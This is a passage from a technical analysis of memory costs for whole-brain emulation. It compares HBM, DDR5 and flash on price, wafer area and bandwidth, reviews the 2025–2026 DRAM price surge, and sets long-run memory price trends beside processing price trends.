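An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM dies (thin pieces of silicon), often eight or twelve, on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias connect each die to the base. The stack sits beside the processor on a shared slab of silicon, which has room for thousands of very short wires. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data connections, while a module of DDR5, the DRAM in current servers, has 64. Naji's *Total Recall* gives a bandwidth of 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes per second (TB/s) for one stack of HBM3E, the previous generation, compared with 50 to 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for a DDR5 module.

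HBM's speed needs extra silicon area. An HBM4 die has 256 banks (sections of memory that can work at the same time), compared with 32 on a DDR5 die. The extra banks need wiring and power, and the vertical connections also take up space. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026) reports that Raghu Sreeramaneni, who designs HBM at Micron, said in August 2026 that HBM needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity, and that the gap grows with each generation. Micron disclosed a ratio of about three for HBM3E in June 2024, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. Yole Group's *Why DRAM prices keep rising in the age of AI* puts the ratio at up to four.

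Production figures lead to a similar result. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will use 22% of the three largest makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of the bits. The other 78% of wafers supply 91% of the bits, so HBM uses about 2.9 times as much wafer area per bit as their other DRAM.

Stacking also wastes good dies. If each of twelve layers had a 1% chance of ruining the stack, about 11% of stacks would fail, and each failure would usually waste eleven good dies. The vertical connections and packaging add more cost. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) estimates that HBM costs roughly three times as much to make as conventional DRAM, while a memory analyst's model in mkwsemiconductors' *Five Fun HBM Facts* gives 3.5 to 4 times for the older HBM3. Wafer area alone accounts for a factor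 of about three, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

### What has happened to the premium

Nobody outside the industry knows exactly what HBM sells for. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a public dataset, explains that only accelerator makers buy it, on confidential contracts, and that there is no public spot market. The available prices are analysts' estimates and leaked asking prices. Here are the most useful ones, converted from dollars per gigabit or per stack:

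| Period | HBM generation | HBM ($ per GB) | Ordinary DRAM ($ per GB) | HBM ÷ DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | HBM3E | about 12–14 | about 2.90 | 4–5 |
| Autumn 2026 | HBM3E (Samsung) | about 12 | 15–24 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Autumn 2026 | HBM4 | about 17 | 15–24 | 0.7–1.1 |
| 2027 (forecasts and asking prices) | HBM4 | 32–53 | unknown | unknown |

The 2025 price of HBM3E is a rough estimate based on two figures. S&P Global (2026) gives Samsung's average revenue from conventional DRAM that year as $0.36, evidently per gigabit, and TrendForce (2025) put HBM3E at four to five times the price of server DDR5. For autumn 2026, The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) gives about $1.50 per gigabit for Samsung's HBM3E. The HBM4 price of $600 for a 36-gigabyte stack is a Korean newspaper's figure, cited by Hart (2026) in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers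 by 2027*. The two DRAM prices, an industry average of $1.90 per gigabit and a contract price of $48 for a two-gigabyte DDR5 chip, both come from TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026).

The 2026 surge in DRAM prices eliminated HBM's price premium over conventional DRAM and, for some products, reversed it. TechInsights said HBM was selling for nearly the same price as conventional DRAM in mid-2026, and Bloomingbit (2026) reported that conventional DRAM had become more expensive per gigabit than HBM. Tom's Hardware still put HBM's price at about five times that of DDR5 in August 2026, but that figure appears to predate the surge.

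TrendForce also found that server DDR5 had begun to earn more per wafer than HBM in the first quarter of 2026. Because HBM uses about three times as much wafer per gigabyte, this shows only that HBM was by then selling for less than about three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5, not that it had become cheaper than DDR5.

The premium disappeared mainly because HBM makers set prices once a year, while conventional DRAM prices change every quarter. According to GamesBeat (2026), HBM prices fell in the year to the second quarter of 2026, partly because HBM3E got cheaper and HBM4 was late.

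HBM's price premium over DDR5 will probably come back. Samsung reportedly asked for a 2027 HBM4 price in the upper half of the $4 to $5 per gigabit range, or about $36 to $38 per gigabyte. The investment bank Bernstein expects $53 per gigabyte, according to Zafar in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Samsung and SK hynix have since settled their 2027 prices without disclosing the increases, according to Lee (2026) in *Samsung and SK hynix's HBM bargaining power confirmed* (in Korean). Price parity is also hard to sustain because HBM costs three times as much to make as DDR5, and suppliers can shift wafers to DDR5. A long-range projection should therefore assume a premium of about three to five times, even though the 2026 premium was close to zero.

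For an emulation project, the price of a whole accelerator matters more than the price of the HBM in it. Zafar also reports Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $7.8 million for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so the rack costs about $376 per gigabyte of HBM, more than twenty times what the HBM sells for. Bernstein's figure of $9.1 million works out to $439 per gigabyte. The rack price also covers processors, networking and ordinary memory.

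### How many full reads per second

Dividing a memory's bandwidth by its capacity gives the number of times per second a computer could read everything in it:

| Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | 80 | 3,350 | 42 |
| One HBM4 stack | 36 | 2,800 | 78 |
| DDR5 server processor, twelve 32 GB modules | 384 | 461 | 1.2 |
| DDR5 server processor, twelve 128 GB modules | 1,536 | 461 | 0.3 |
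| Fast data-centre flash drive | 7,680 | 14 | 0.002 |

The H100 figures are NVIDIA's for its faster version, and the HBM4 bandwidth is Micron's. The DDR5 rows assume twelve channels at 38.4 GB/s each, as on AMD's EPYC 9004 server processors. At the 50 to 100 GB/s that Naji gives for a DDR5 module, the same 128-gigabyte modules could be read in full 0.4 to 0.8 times per second. The read rate depends just as much on module size. Smaller modules give more bandwidth per gigabyte, but the buyer then needs more processors to hold the same network.

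With event-driven synapses and neurons that fire about once a second, the program reads the whole synaptic memory about once a second. HBM has enough bandwidth for 42 full reads a second. A DDR5 server with small modules could just manage one, and a server with large modules would run the emulation at about a third of real-time speed. The Roadmap's spiking network stores 8,000 TB, which would fill the memory of 100,000 H100s, but reading it all once a second takes the bandwidth of only 2,400.

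A program that updates every synapse each millisecond must read all synaptic state 1,000 times per second, which HBM can't do either. The same network would need the bandwidth of 2.4 million H100s, but only 150,000 H100s for 32-bit processing. Bandwidth is therefore the limit for time-stepped synapses, although a count of operations would suggest that processing is. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the bandwidth requirement rises tenfold.

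Synaptic delays could reduce this. Suppose every signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to reach its target. The program can then load one neuron with all its incoming synapses and run fifteen steps of 0.1 milliseconds before moving to the next, because no signal sent during those steps can arrive before they end. At eight bytes each, 10,000 synapses take 80 kilobytes, which fits in a GPU's on-chip memory. Running fifteen steps per load cuts the number of full reads from 10,000 per second to about 670, which is still sixteen times what an H100 can supply.

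### Scattered data, learning and bursts

The estimates above assume that the program uses every byte it fetches. A server processor fetches memory in 64-byte blocks, called cache lines, and may need only a few of those bytes. Suppose the 8,000 TB are spread over 5,200 processors with 1.5 TB of DDR5 each. If a neuron's 10,000 outgoing synapses are scattered evenly, each processor holds about two of them. Each time the neuron spikes, every processor then fetches 64 bytes to read 16, which is four times the traffic in the simple count.

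The processor then has to add each synapse's strength to the input that the target neuron will receive after the delay. With more than 16 million neurons per processor, and separate totals for each of the next several milliseconds, those inputs are unlikely to fit in the cache (the small, fast memory on the processor itself). The processor may therefore have to fetch another 64-byte line for each synapse and write it back. That would bring the total to 160 bytes of traffic per eight-byte synapse, or twenty times the simple count. At one spike per second, the network would then run about 67 times slower than real time.

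GPUs waste less bandwidth because they can fetch as little as 32 bytes at a time. Dividing the neurons among 100,000 H100s also leaves fewer than a million on each, so their inputs come much closer to fitting in on-chip memory. If the inputs fit, the traffic is four times the simple count, so the H100s could keep up with about ten spikes per second from each neuron instead of 42. HBM also has more banks, which let it handle more scattered requests at once.

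Real wiring is easier to handle than this example because many of its connections are short. A program that keeps neighbouring neurons on the same processor can store their shared synapses together and use more of each cache line. It can also sort spikes by target before delivering them, though sorting takes time.

Most programs also update the neurons at every step, which adds memory traffic. At 20 bytes each, 86 billion neurons take only 1.7 TB, but reading them all 10,000 times a second would take 17,000 TB/s, twice as much bandwidth as the synapses. The program therefore has to keep the neurons in cache or run several steps on each before moving on. Split across the H100s, the neuron state is about 17 MB per chip, which fits in cache. Split across the 5,200 server processors, it is about 330 MB per processor, close to the limit of even very large server caches.

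Learning at least doubles the synaptic traffic, since the program has to write each changed synapse back to memory. A rule that also adjusts a synapse when the receiving neuron fires can double the traffic again, because the program has to access the synapse then too. The simulator NEST avoids this extra access by recording the receiving neuron's recent spikes and making the adjustment the next time a spike reaches the synapse.

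Spikes also come in bursts. At an average of one spike per second, about 0.1% of neurons fire in a typical millisecond. If 2% fire together, that millisecond needs twenty times the usual bandwidth. If the data were perfectly organised, HBM could keep up, but DDR5 would fall behind and the emulation would slow down briefly. The delay might be harmless in a simulation with no outside contact, but it would matter more in an emulation that controls a body or holds a conversation, depending on how long it lasted.

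### Two large runs as a test

The 2014 NEST simulation is a test of the calculation on ordinary DRAM. Each node of the K computer had 16 GB of memory and 64 GB/s of bandwidth. The network used 1,070 TB, so the machine could have read all of it about five times per second. Neurons fired about 4.5 times per second, so by this simple calculation one simulated second should have taken slightly less than a second, but it took 2,482 seconds.

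Scattered lookups probably account for much of the difference. Each thread had to check every spike in the network for local targets. With 1.86 billion neurons, that is about 8.4 billion checks per thread for each simulated second. Dividing the 2,482-second run time by that number gives about 300 nanoseconds per check, or roughly three scattered memory reads at 100 nanoseconds each. The threads were slowed by waiting for individual reads to finish, and more bandwidth would have done little to shorten that wait.

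The Fudan simulation shows that HBM alone doesn't solve this. GPUs of its generation with 16 gigabytes of HBM could typically move 0.7 to 1 TB/s, enough to read that entire memory about 45 to 60 times per second. At 7 spikes per second, reading the synapses should have taken less than a fifth of a second for each simulated second, but even the fastest run took 65 seconds, mostly because of communication and scattered access.

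The bandwidth calculation is therefore better at ruling memories out than at showing that one will be fast enough. If neurons fire once a second, a memory must deliver at least one full read per second to run this kind of network in real time. Even with forty reads per second, whether the network runs in real time still depends on the software and the interconnect.

### Flash as a store for synapses

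TechRadar gives a benchmark price of $30.61 for a 16-gigabyte flash chip, or about $1.90 per gigabyte, which is an eighth of the lower DRAM price. But the drive in the table takes about nine minutes to read in full, so reading all the synapses every second would require about 550 times as many drives as storing them. That raises the cost to about $1,050 per gigabyte of synaptic state. DRAM would still be cheaper even if flash cost a tenth of the benchmark price.

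Learning would also wear the drives out. Data-centre drives are commonly rated for one full rewrite a day for five years, or 1,825 rewrites. An emulation that learns at one spike per second rewrites its synapses 86,400 times a day. At that rate, flash fast enough to keep up would reach its rated life in half an hour. If the emulation were slowed down 550 times to match the drive's reading speed, the drive would reach its rated life in about twelve days, assuming it could write as fast as it reads.

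The wear could be much worse than that, because flash writes data in pages of several thousand bytes. Changing one synapse can mean rewriting a whole page. A program could collect the changes in DRAM and write them to flash once a day, but if most synapses change within minutes, the DRAM would have to hold most of the network anyway.

Flash works much better for backups and paused emulations. About 1,040 of these drives could hold the Roadmap's spiking network and, all reading in parallel, load it into DRAM in about nine minutes. An emulation could also run from them at hundreds of times slower than real time, if it learned little or saved its changes rarely.

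### Which updating schemes need HBM

DDR5 is much cheaper than HBM for capacity, but HBM is cheaper for bandwidth. A 32-gigabyte DDR5 module costs about $490 at $15.20 per gigabyte and moves 38.4 GB/s, so each GB/s costs about $13. If the whole network must be read r times per second, and r is more than about one, the DDR5 for each gigabyte of synapses costs about $13 × r. Storing a gigabyte of synapses in the HBM of a Rubin rack costs $376 at any rate up to 78 full reads per second.

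The two costs are equal at about 30 full reads per second, or about 15 if the rest of the DDR5 server costs as much as its memory. Below that range DDR5 is cheaper, and above it the accelerators are:

| Updating scheme | Full reads per second, or equivalent traffic | Cheaper memory |
|---|---|---|
| Event-driven, fixed strengths, 1 spike per second, well-organised data | 1 | DDR5, by a factor of 12 or more |
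| The same, with learning | 2 | DDR5 |
| Event-driven with learning, 7 spikes per second | 14 | roughly equal, counting the whole server |
| Event-driven, fixed strengths, 1 spike per second, badly scattered data | up to 20 on DDR5 | roughly equal |
| Every synapse loaded once every 1 to 1.5 milliseconds | 670–1,000 | HBM, with 9 to 13 times the chips needed for capacity |

Event-driven emulations don't necessarily need HBM. If firing rates are low and the data is carefully laid out, ordinary DRAM could hold the synapses at a fraction of the cost. Nobody has demonstrated this in real time at anything near human scale, and the advantage could disappear if either condition fails.

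A machine with both HBM and DDR5 might get some of the benefits of each. Yole Group describes an AI server with about 1.6 TB of HBM and 3 TB of DDR5, so about a third of its memory is HBM. Firing rates vary between neurons, so the program could keep the synapses of the most active ones in HBM. If that third of the synapses received 80% of the spikes, the program would have to read each of the others only 0.3 times per second on average, which is about the rate that DDR5 with large modules can support. A GPU would also need a fast enough connection to the server's DDR5.

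Detailed compartment models need HBM or something faster, because the voltage in every compartment changes continuously. At the Roadmap's level 5, one neuron's variables take about 100 kilobytes, so a program could load a neuron into on-chip memory and run 1.5 milliseconds of steps before loading the next. Supplying the bandwidth for that would take about 2 million H100s, or about 8 million with 32-bit variables if a whole neuron still fit in on-chip memory. The processing would take 15 million. Bandwidth is therefore a smaller problem than processing, but only if the program reuses data while it is on the chip, because fetching every variable from HBM at each step would take fifteen times as much bandwidth.

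## How memory prices have moved against processing prices

Memory prices in autumn 2026 were unusually high, so they are a poor guide to what memory for an emulation would cost in ten or thirty years. The Roadmap assumed that memory would keep getting ten times cheaper every 4.8 years. After 2010, a tenfold drop took closer to 14 years, and in 2025 and 2026 prices rose. Processing kept getting cheaper, at a rate that depends on which kind of arithmetic an emulation can use.

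### The long record

The longest series is John McCallum's collection of memory prices, which Sandberg and Bostrom used. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* analysed it and found that the price of a gigabyte, in 2020 dollars, fell by about 36% a year from 1957 to 2018, or tenfold every 5.1 years. A second dataset, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, shows a fall of 33% a year from 1991 to 2019, or tenfold every 5.8 years. AI Impacts took the second dataset from a published graph and didn't know where the firm got its numbers. Some may have come from McCallum, so the agreement between the two isn't strong confirmation.

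In both datasets, prices fell much more slowly from 2010. McCallum's prices fell by 15% a year and the Objective Analysis prices by 12%. A tenfold fall would take 14 years at the first rate and 18.5 years at the second. After fifteen years, a price that falls by 15% a year is about seventy times higher than one that starts at the same level and falls by 36% a year.

The choice of years could exaggerate the slowdown, because McCallum's data in this analysis ends in 2018, when memory was expensive. TechRadar cites estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that put the 2018 peak at about $1 per gigabit ($8 per gigabyte) for server memory, and a low for DRAM in general at 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. If that low was in 2023, the price fell at a rate of tenfold every 7 to 10 years, which is slower than the old trend even though the period runs from a peak to a low.

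*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that a gigabyte of DDR4, the generation before DDR5, cost 0.54 times as much in 2025 as in 2022. The price fell by about 19% a year, and at that rate would fall tenfold in 11 years. The evidence from before the surge, including this narrower comparison, fits a tenfold fall every 10 to 20 years much better than one every five.

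### Retail, contract and spot prices

Stanford's dataset continues McCallum's series to the present. From mid-2024 it uses the cheapest new consumer memory module on Amazon each month. Shim, who compiles it, warns that the series may shift slightly where the two sources join, because Amazon's clearance prices can be lower than the prices McCallum recorded. The dataset uses listed prices, which may differ from what buyers paid. The raw data is in nominal dollars, so if inflation is 2 to 3% a year, a real annual fall of 15% appears as a nominal fall of 12 or 13%.

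Large buyers don't pay retail prices. They negotiate contracts with the manufacturers, usually for a quarter at a time, while traders buy and sell smaller amounts for immediate delivery on the spot market. An emulation project that needed thousands of terabytes would almost certainly buy on contract. All three kinds of price rose in the surge, but not by the same amount:

| Kind of price | Before the surge ($ per GB) | Latest ($ per GB) | Multiplied by |
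|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 32 GB DDR5 kit | 2.69 (September 2025) | 21.10 (November 2026) | 7.8 |
| Contract, 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | 4.35 (October 2025) | 24.00 (September 2026) | 5.5 |
| Average for all DRAM, including HBM | 1.60–2.40 (the earlier low) | 15.20 (third quarter of 2026) | 6–10 |

The earlier retail price is what one blogger paid for a kit, according to Battlepenguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026). The later price, about $675, is a US average from Pritchard's *RAM Prices in 2027* (2026), so the two may not describe the same product. TechRadar reports the other figures.

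Spot prices are a poor basis for a long-range trend because they swing much more widely than contract prices and spot trading can be thin. PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%* reported in April 2026 that spot prices had risen by well over 2,000% within a year before a small dip. DRAM contract prices rose by nearly 400% between September 2025 and May 2026, according to Knight's *NAND contract prices surge over 600% since September 2025, DRAM up ~400%*. In July 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* described spot trading as thin.

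Buyers could not avoid the surge by switching to older memory. In October 2026 a one-gigabyte DDR4 chip reached a record contract price of $27.50, more per gigabyte than the newer, faster DDR5. Manufacturers had planned to stop making DDR4, and Hutcheson (2025) noted in *The Chip Insider®* that the shortage had already pushed its price above DDR5's in 2025.

### From glut to shortage

The cheap memory of 2023 came from a glut. Hutcheson says that the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory at the start of that year. Micron, one of the three large manufacturers, cut its investment and production, and its average DRAM price still fell by almost half over the fiscal year. Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026) collects the later changes from Micron's annual reports: a rise of slightly over 10% in fiscal 2024, a little over 40% in 2025 and about 180% in 2026. Multiplied together, these make the 2026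 average about 4.4 times the 2023 average, but only 2.2 to 2.5 times the 2022 average. A projection that started from the 2023 price would therefore make the surge look nearly twice as large as one that started a year earlier. (Micron's average also rises when it sells more of its expensive products, such as HBM.)

The surge began in the second half of 2025, when cloud companies were building data centres quickly and buying memory for ordinary servers as well as AI accelerators. In October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in conventional DRAM contract prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. The actual increase was 45–50%, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026).

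TrendForce then expected prices to rise another 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026 and later raised that forecast to 90–95%, as Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) reported. By April, prices had passed the most extreme scenario analysts had modelled, according to TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026). Increases slowed after that. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 13–18% for the third quarter, because phone and PC makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

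This spending brought very little extra memory to market. In the third quarter of 2026, global DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments, measured in bits, rose only about 4%. Demand was growing far faster than shipments. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped grows a little over fourfold each year. Making HBM also takes up factory capacity that could otherwise be used for ordinary DRAM.

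### How the end year changes the rate

In an August 2026 post reported by TechSpot, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire compared memory prices with those of 2007. The comparison is roughly right in nominal terms. The Roadmap's tables imply a price of $20 to $25 per gigabyte in 2008, and the average retail kit cost about $21 per gigabyte in November 2026. But US consumer prices rose by about half over that period, so memory was still around a third cheaper in real terms.

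The rate of decline since 2008 therefore depends almost entirely on where the calculation stops. These rates start from $22.50 in mid-2008:

| Last retail price used | $ per GB | Annual fall, nominal | Annual fall, real | Tenfold time, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2.69 | 12% | 14% | 16 years |
| March 2026 | 11.56 | 4% | 6% | 38 years |
| November 2026 | 21.10 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 90 years |

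The first row agrees well with AI Impacts' rates from 2010, which suggests that the slower trend continued until the surge. The last row is useless as a forecast because a shortage that began in late 2025 distorts its 18-year trend.

The surge distorts a line fitted to every year's price less than a calculation from two points, but it still has an effect. Suppose prices had fallen by 15% a year from 2010 to 2025, and the 2026 price was eight times the trend. A fit from 2010 to 2026 would then give a tenfold time of 19 years instead of 14, and a second year at eight times the trend would raise it to almost 25. In a fit that starts in 1957, the tenfold time would hardly change, rising from about 5.1 to 5.2 years. The longer fit is stable only because five decades of fast progress outweigh everything since, so it barely reflects either the slowdown or the surge.

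The slowdown also affected memory prices more than the surge did. If prices had followed the old trend after 2010, a gigabyte would have cost around 4 cents by September 2025 instead of $2.69. The surge then multiplied the price by about eight. Reversing that increase would take thirteen years if prices fell 15% a year, but a shortage can end much sooner.

### Why the decline slowed

A DRAM cell consists of one transistor and one capacitor, which holds the charge. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute DRAM's early progress to the same scaling laws that improved processors. Each new generation fitted more transistors onto a chip, and smaller transistors used less power. AI Impacts also suspected that this explained the long fall in DRAM prices, but didn't investigate.

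The capacitor is harder to shrink than the transistor. To read a cell, the chip connects its capacitor to a long wire and detects a tiny change in the wire's voltage. Even in a very small cell, the capacitor must hold enough charge to produce that change, and the charge it can hold depends on the area of its plates. Manufacturers have kept the area up by making capacitors taller as they get narrower. But very tall, thin structures are hard to etch evenly and can lean into each other, so each further reduction takes more work and saves less.

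The industry has also become concentrated. In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together earned just over 90% of DRAM revenue. Three companies can hold back investment more easily than a dozen competitors can, which probably keeps prices higher on average, though prices can still collapse, as they did in 2023.

Memory supply is slow to rise and slow to fall. A new factory takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*. Companies order factories when prices are high and open them years later, often after demand has changed. This delay explains the booms and gluts, but only the cost of making each bit can explain the slower fifteen-year trend.

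### When the shortage might end

Micron's accounts are good evidence that the 2026 price is mostly profit. Its gross margin, which covers flash as well as DRAM, was 86.8% in the latest quarter, so its products cost about 13% of their selling price to make. If the same share applied to DRAM at the industry's average price of $15.20 per gigabyte, the production cost would be about $2, close to the price before the surge. Prices could then fall to about a seventh of their current level before manufacturers lost money on each sale. Whether they do depends on how long buyers keep competing for the same supply.

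In November 2026, TrendForce forecast that memory contract prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. In a scenario that is worse for manufacturers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027 and fall further. TrendForce points to new factories, weak demand for consumer electronics, tighter US export rules and doubts about how many data centres companies will build. Harvard Business School professor Willy Shih, cited by TechRadar, expects enough new supply in late 2027 or 2028 and notes that memory booms have always ended this way.

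The manufacturers disagree with TrendForce. Micron says supply will be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and its first new Idaho factory won't produce wafers until mid-2027. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, citing complex manufacturing and the time it takes to build factories. Digitec's *Trendforce* attributes part of the disagreement to scope, since TrendForce forecasts conventional DRAM prices while the companies describe the whole memory market, including HBM. The companies also made their statements earlier, and the perception that memory is scarce helps them negotiate. These differences don't resolve the conflict over 2028, when TrendForce expects prices to fall and Micron expects a tighter market.

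TechInsights argues that the usual cycle has weakened because AI companies will pay almost any price for memory. Consumers have been less willing to pay, and smartphone and PC shipments both fell by about a fifth in the third quarter of 2026. But AI companies can buy the memory that consumers don't. When Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server memory, North American cloud companies bought most of what was freed up.

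Long contracts might also delay a fall in prices. Micron has signed 26 agreements that oblige customers to pay for memory whether they take it or not, and it expects the agreements to cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Hutcheson wrote in November 2025 that he would be surprised to see long-term agreements return, and that they wouldn't be permanent if they did. He was wrong about their return, but he may still be right that they won't last, since customers with more memory than they need have good reason to cut their orders outside the agreements.

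EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, which add up to a further price rise of 8% to 31% over the year. The investment firm GF Securities expects prices to peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and fall to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. GF's range for the fall is 25% to 75%, which means a 2028 price between $4 and $12. If prices had instead fallen by 15% a year from Samsung's 2025 average of about $2.90, a gigabyte would cost $1.80 in 2028, less than half of GF's lowest figure.

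None of these forecasts deserves much confidence. TrendForce underestimated the rise in late 2025 by more than half, in a forecast made only two months before the quarter ended. In early November 2026 it expected price increases to speed up in the first quarter of 2027, and less than two weeks later it forecast that they would slow down. Still, most of the evidence points to a large fall in prices once new factories open. That would bring prices back towards the cost of production, but new factories alone wouldn't restore the old 36% trend, which ended long before the shortage began.

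### What new cell designs could change

Making memory prices fall faster would probably require a different kind of memory cell. In today's standard design, a cell takes up about 6F², where F is the size of the smallest feature the factory can make. A 4F² design stands the transistor upright and puts the capacitor above or below it, which would fit 50% more cells onto a wafer. If the wafer cost no more to make, the price per gigabyte would fall by a third. This one-time gain would equal about two and a half years of price declines at 15% a year.

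Manufacturers disagree about whether the 4F² design is worth pursuing. The Chinese business news site Yicai (2026) reported in October that CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker, was betting on it and might soon bring it to production. Micron's president said his company had studied the design for 20 years and saw no workable way to keep shrinking it.

3D DRAM would stack memory cells in layers, as flash memory already does. Manufacturers could then add layers when they could no longer shrink the cells. To restore the 36% trend for a decade, stacking would have to make bits about 17 times cheaper than the slower trend alone would. Seventeen layers would be enough only if they cost no more to make than one, but each layer adds manufacturing steps.

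Stacking also wouldn't prevent shortages. Flash contract prices rose by more than 600% between September 2025 and May 2026, even more than DRAM prices. The forecasts of cheaper memory in 2028 depend on factories already under construction, so there is no good reason to project a gain from 3D DRAM before the 2030s.

### Processing power per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation (45% in nominal terms). At 49% a year, performance gets ten times cheaper every 5.8 years. The 90% range is 36% to 66% a year, which corresponds to a tenfold drop in price every 7.5 to 4.5 years.

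Three years is a short period for a trend, and most of the gain came after mid-2024. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until then, and roughly doubled annually afterwards as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives nearly the same rate. NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, delivers about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 for about 5.5 times the price in real terms. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, which is equivalent to a tenfold improvement every 5.7 years.

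These figures leave out most of the gain from lower precision. Epoch multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. If the GB300's rating uses its fastest format, 4-bit, and the P100's uses 16-bit, a plain count of operations would show an 800-fold gain. Operations would have become about 150 times cheaper, with the price falling tenfold about every four years. Lower precision would account for roughly a quarter of the annual progress in that count, on a logarithmic scale.

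An emulation probably couldn't use that part of the gain, because neuron models usually store their variables in 32 bits. Epoch's 49% still includes tensor cores, which brain simulations mostly can't use either. Epoch AI's older study of GPUs from 2006 to 2021 may be a better guide for such simulations. It found that performance per dollar rose tenfold every 8.2 years for all GPUs and every 6.9 years for those used in machine learning. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses only 32-bit speed, to keep comparisons between old and new chips consistent.

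Even the 8.2-year figure may be too optimistic for the newest accelerators. NVIDIA's Rubin has only 1.9 times the 32-bit speed of the H100 on its general-purpose cores. Epoch puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023, so a Rubin would have to cost less than about $58,000 to give more 32-bit speed per dollar than the H100. Morgan Stanley's estimate for a full rack comes to $108,000 per GPU. Much of that pays for networking and other parts, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gain was small at best. Chip designers have used their extra transistors mainly for the dense, low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

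Accelerator prices include memory, so the two trends aren't fully separate. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in spending on AI chip components between 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's price-performance data ends in 2025, before most of the surge in memory prices, so later figures may look worse.

### Memory on each accelerator

In an earlier Epoch report, which ALLPCB reposted, the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips grew more slowly than their processing speed. Recent generations have caught up. NVIDIA went from 80 GB on the H100 to 141 GB on the H200, 192 GB on the B200 and 288 GB on the B300, according to *HBM content per AI accelerator*. Bandwidth more than doubled between the H100 and the B200, to 8 TB/s. Rubin has no more memory than the B300, but eight stacks of HBM4 could supply about 22 TB/s. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026,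 the annual growth rates per chip were therefore:

| | Growth | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times | 38% |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.7 times | 61% |
| 16-bit speed, tensor cores | 4.0 times | 42% |
| 32-bit speed, general cores | 1.9 times | 18% |

Memory per dollar grew more slowly than memory per chip, because the chips became more expensive. At $30,000, an H100 cost $375 per gigabyte of memory in 2023. Epoch's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for the GB300, or about $150 per gigabyte, if they use the 15,000 teraFLOP/s that NVIDIA gives for 4-bit arithmetic. The cost per gigabyte fell because each processor had more memory attached, since Ma and Patterson found that HBM itself became 1.35 times as expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025.

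Buyers of whole accelerators therefore paid much less per gigabyte of memory up to 2025, even though the HBM inside cost more. That can't continue indefinitely, because as memory becomes a larger share of an accelerator's price, the accelerator's price per gigabyte gets closer to that of the HBM itself.

### The rates side by side

Memory was getting cheaper faster than processing when the Roadmap's authors made their commodity forecast, and since about 2010 the order has reversed. With tenfold times of 14 years for memory and 8.2 for processing, the cost of an emulation's memory relative to its processing grows tenfold in about 20 years. If processing follows Epoch's latest trend instead, that takes about ten years. The table converts all the processing rates into annual falls in price so that they can stand beside the memory rates:

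| What the trend tracks | Period | Annual fall in price | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, McCallum | 1957–2018 | 36% | 5.1 |
| DRAM, Objective Analysis | 1991–2019 | 33% | 5.8 |
| DRAM, McCallum | 2010–2018 | 15% | 14 |
| DRAM, Objective Analysis | 2010–2019 | 12% | 18.5 |
| DDR4, Ma and Patterson | 2022–2025 | 19% | 11 |
| DRAM, retail, two points | 2008 to September 2025 | 14% | 16 |
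| DRAM, retail, two points | 2008 to November 2026 | 2.5% | 90 |
| FLOP/s, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 25% | 8.2 |
| FLOP/s, machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 29% | 6.9 |
| AI chips, adjusted for precision | 2023–2025 | 33% | 5.8 |
| AI chips, operations at any precision, two points | 2016–2025 | 43% | about 4 |

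## The projection recomputed with memory priced separately

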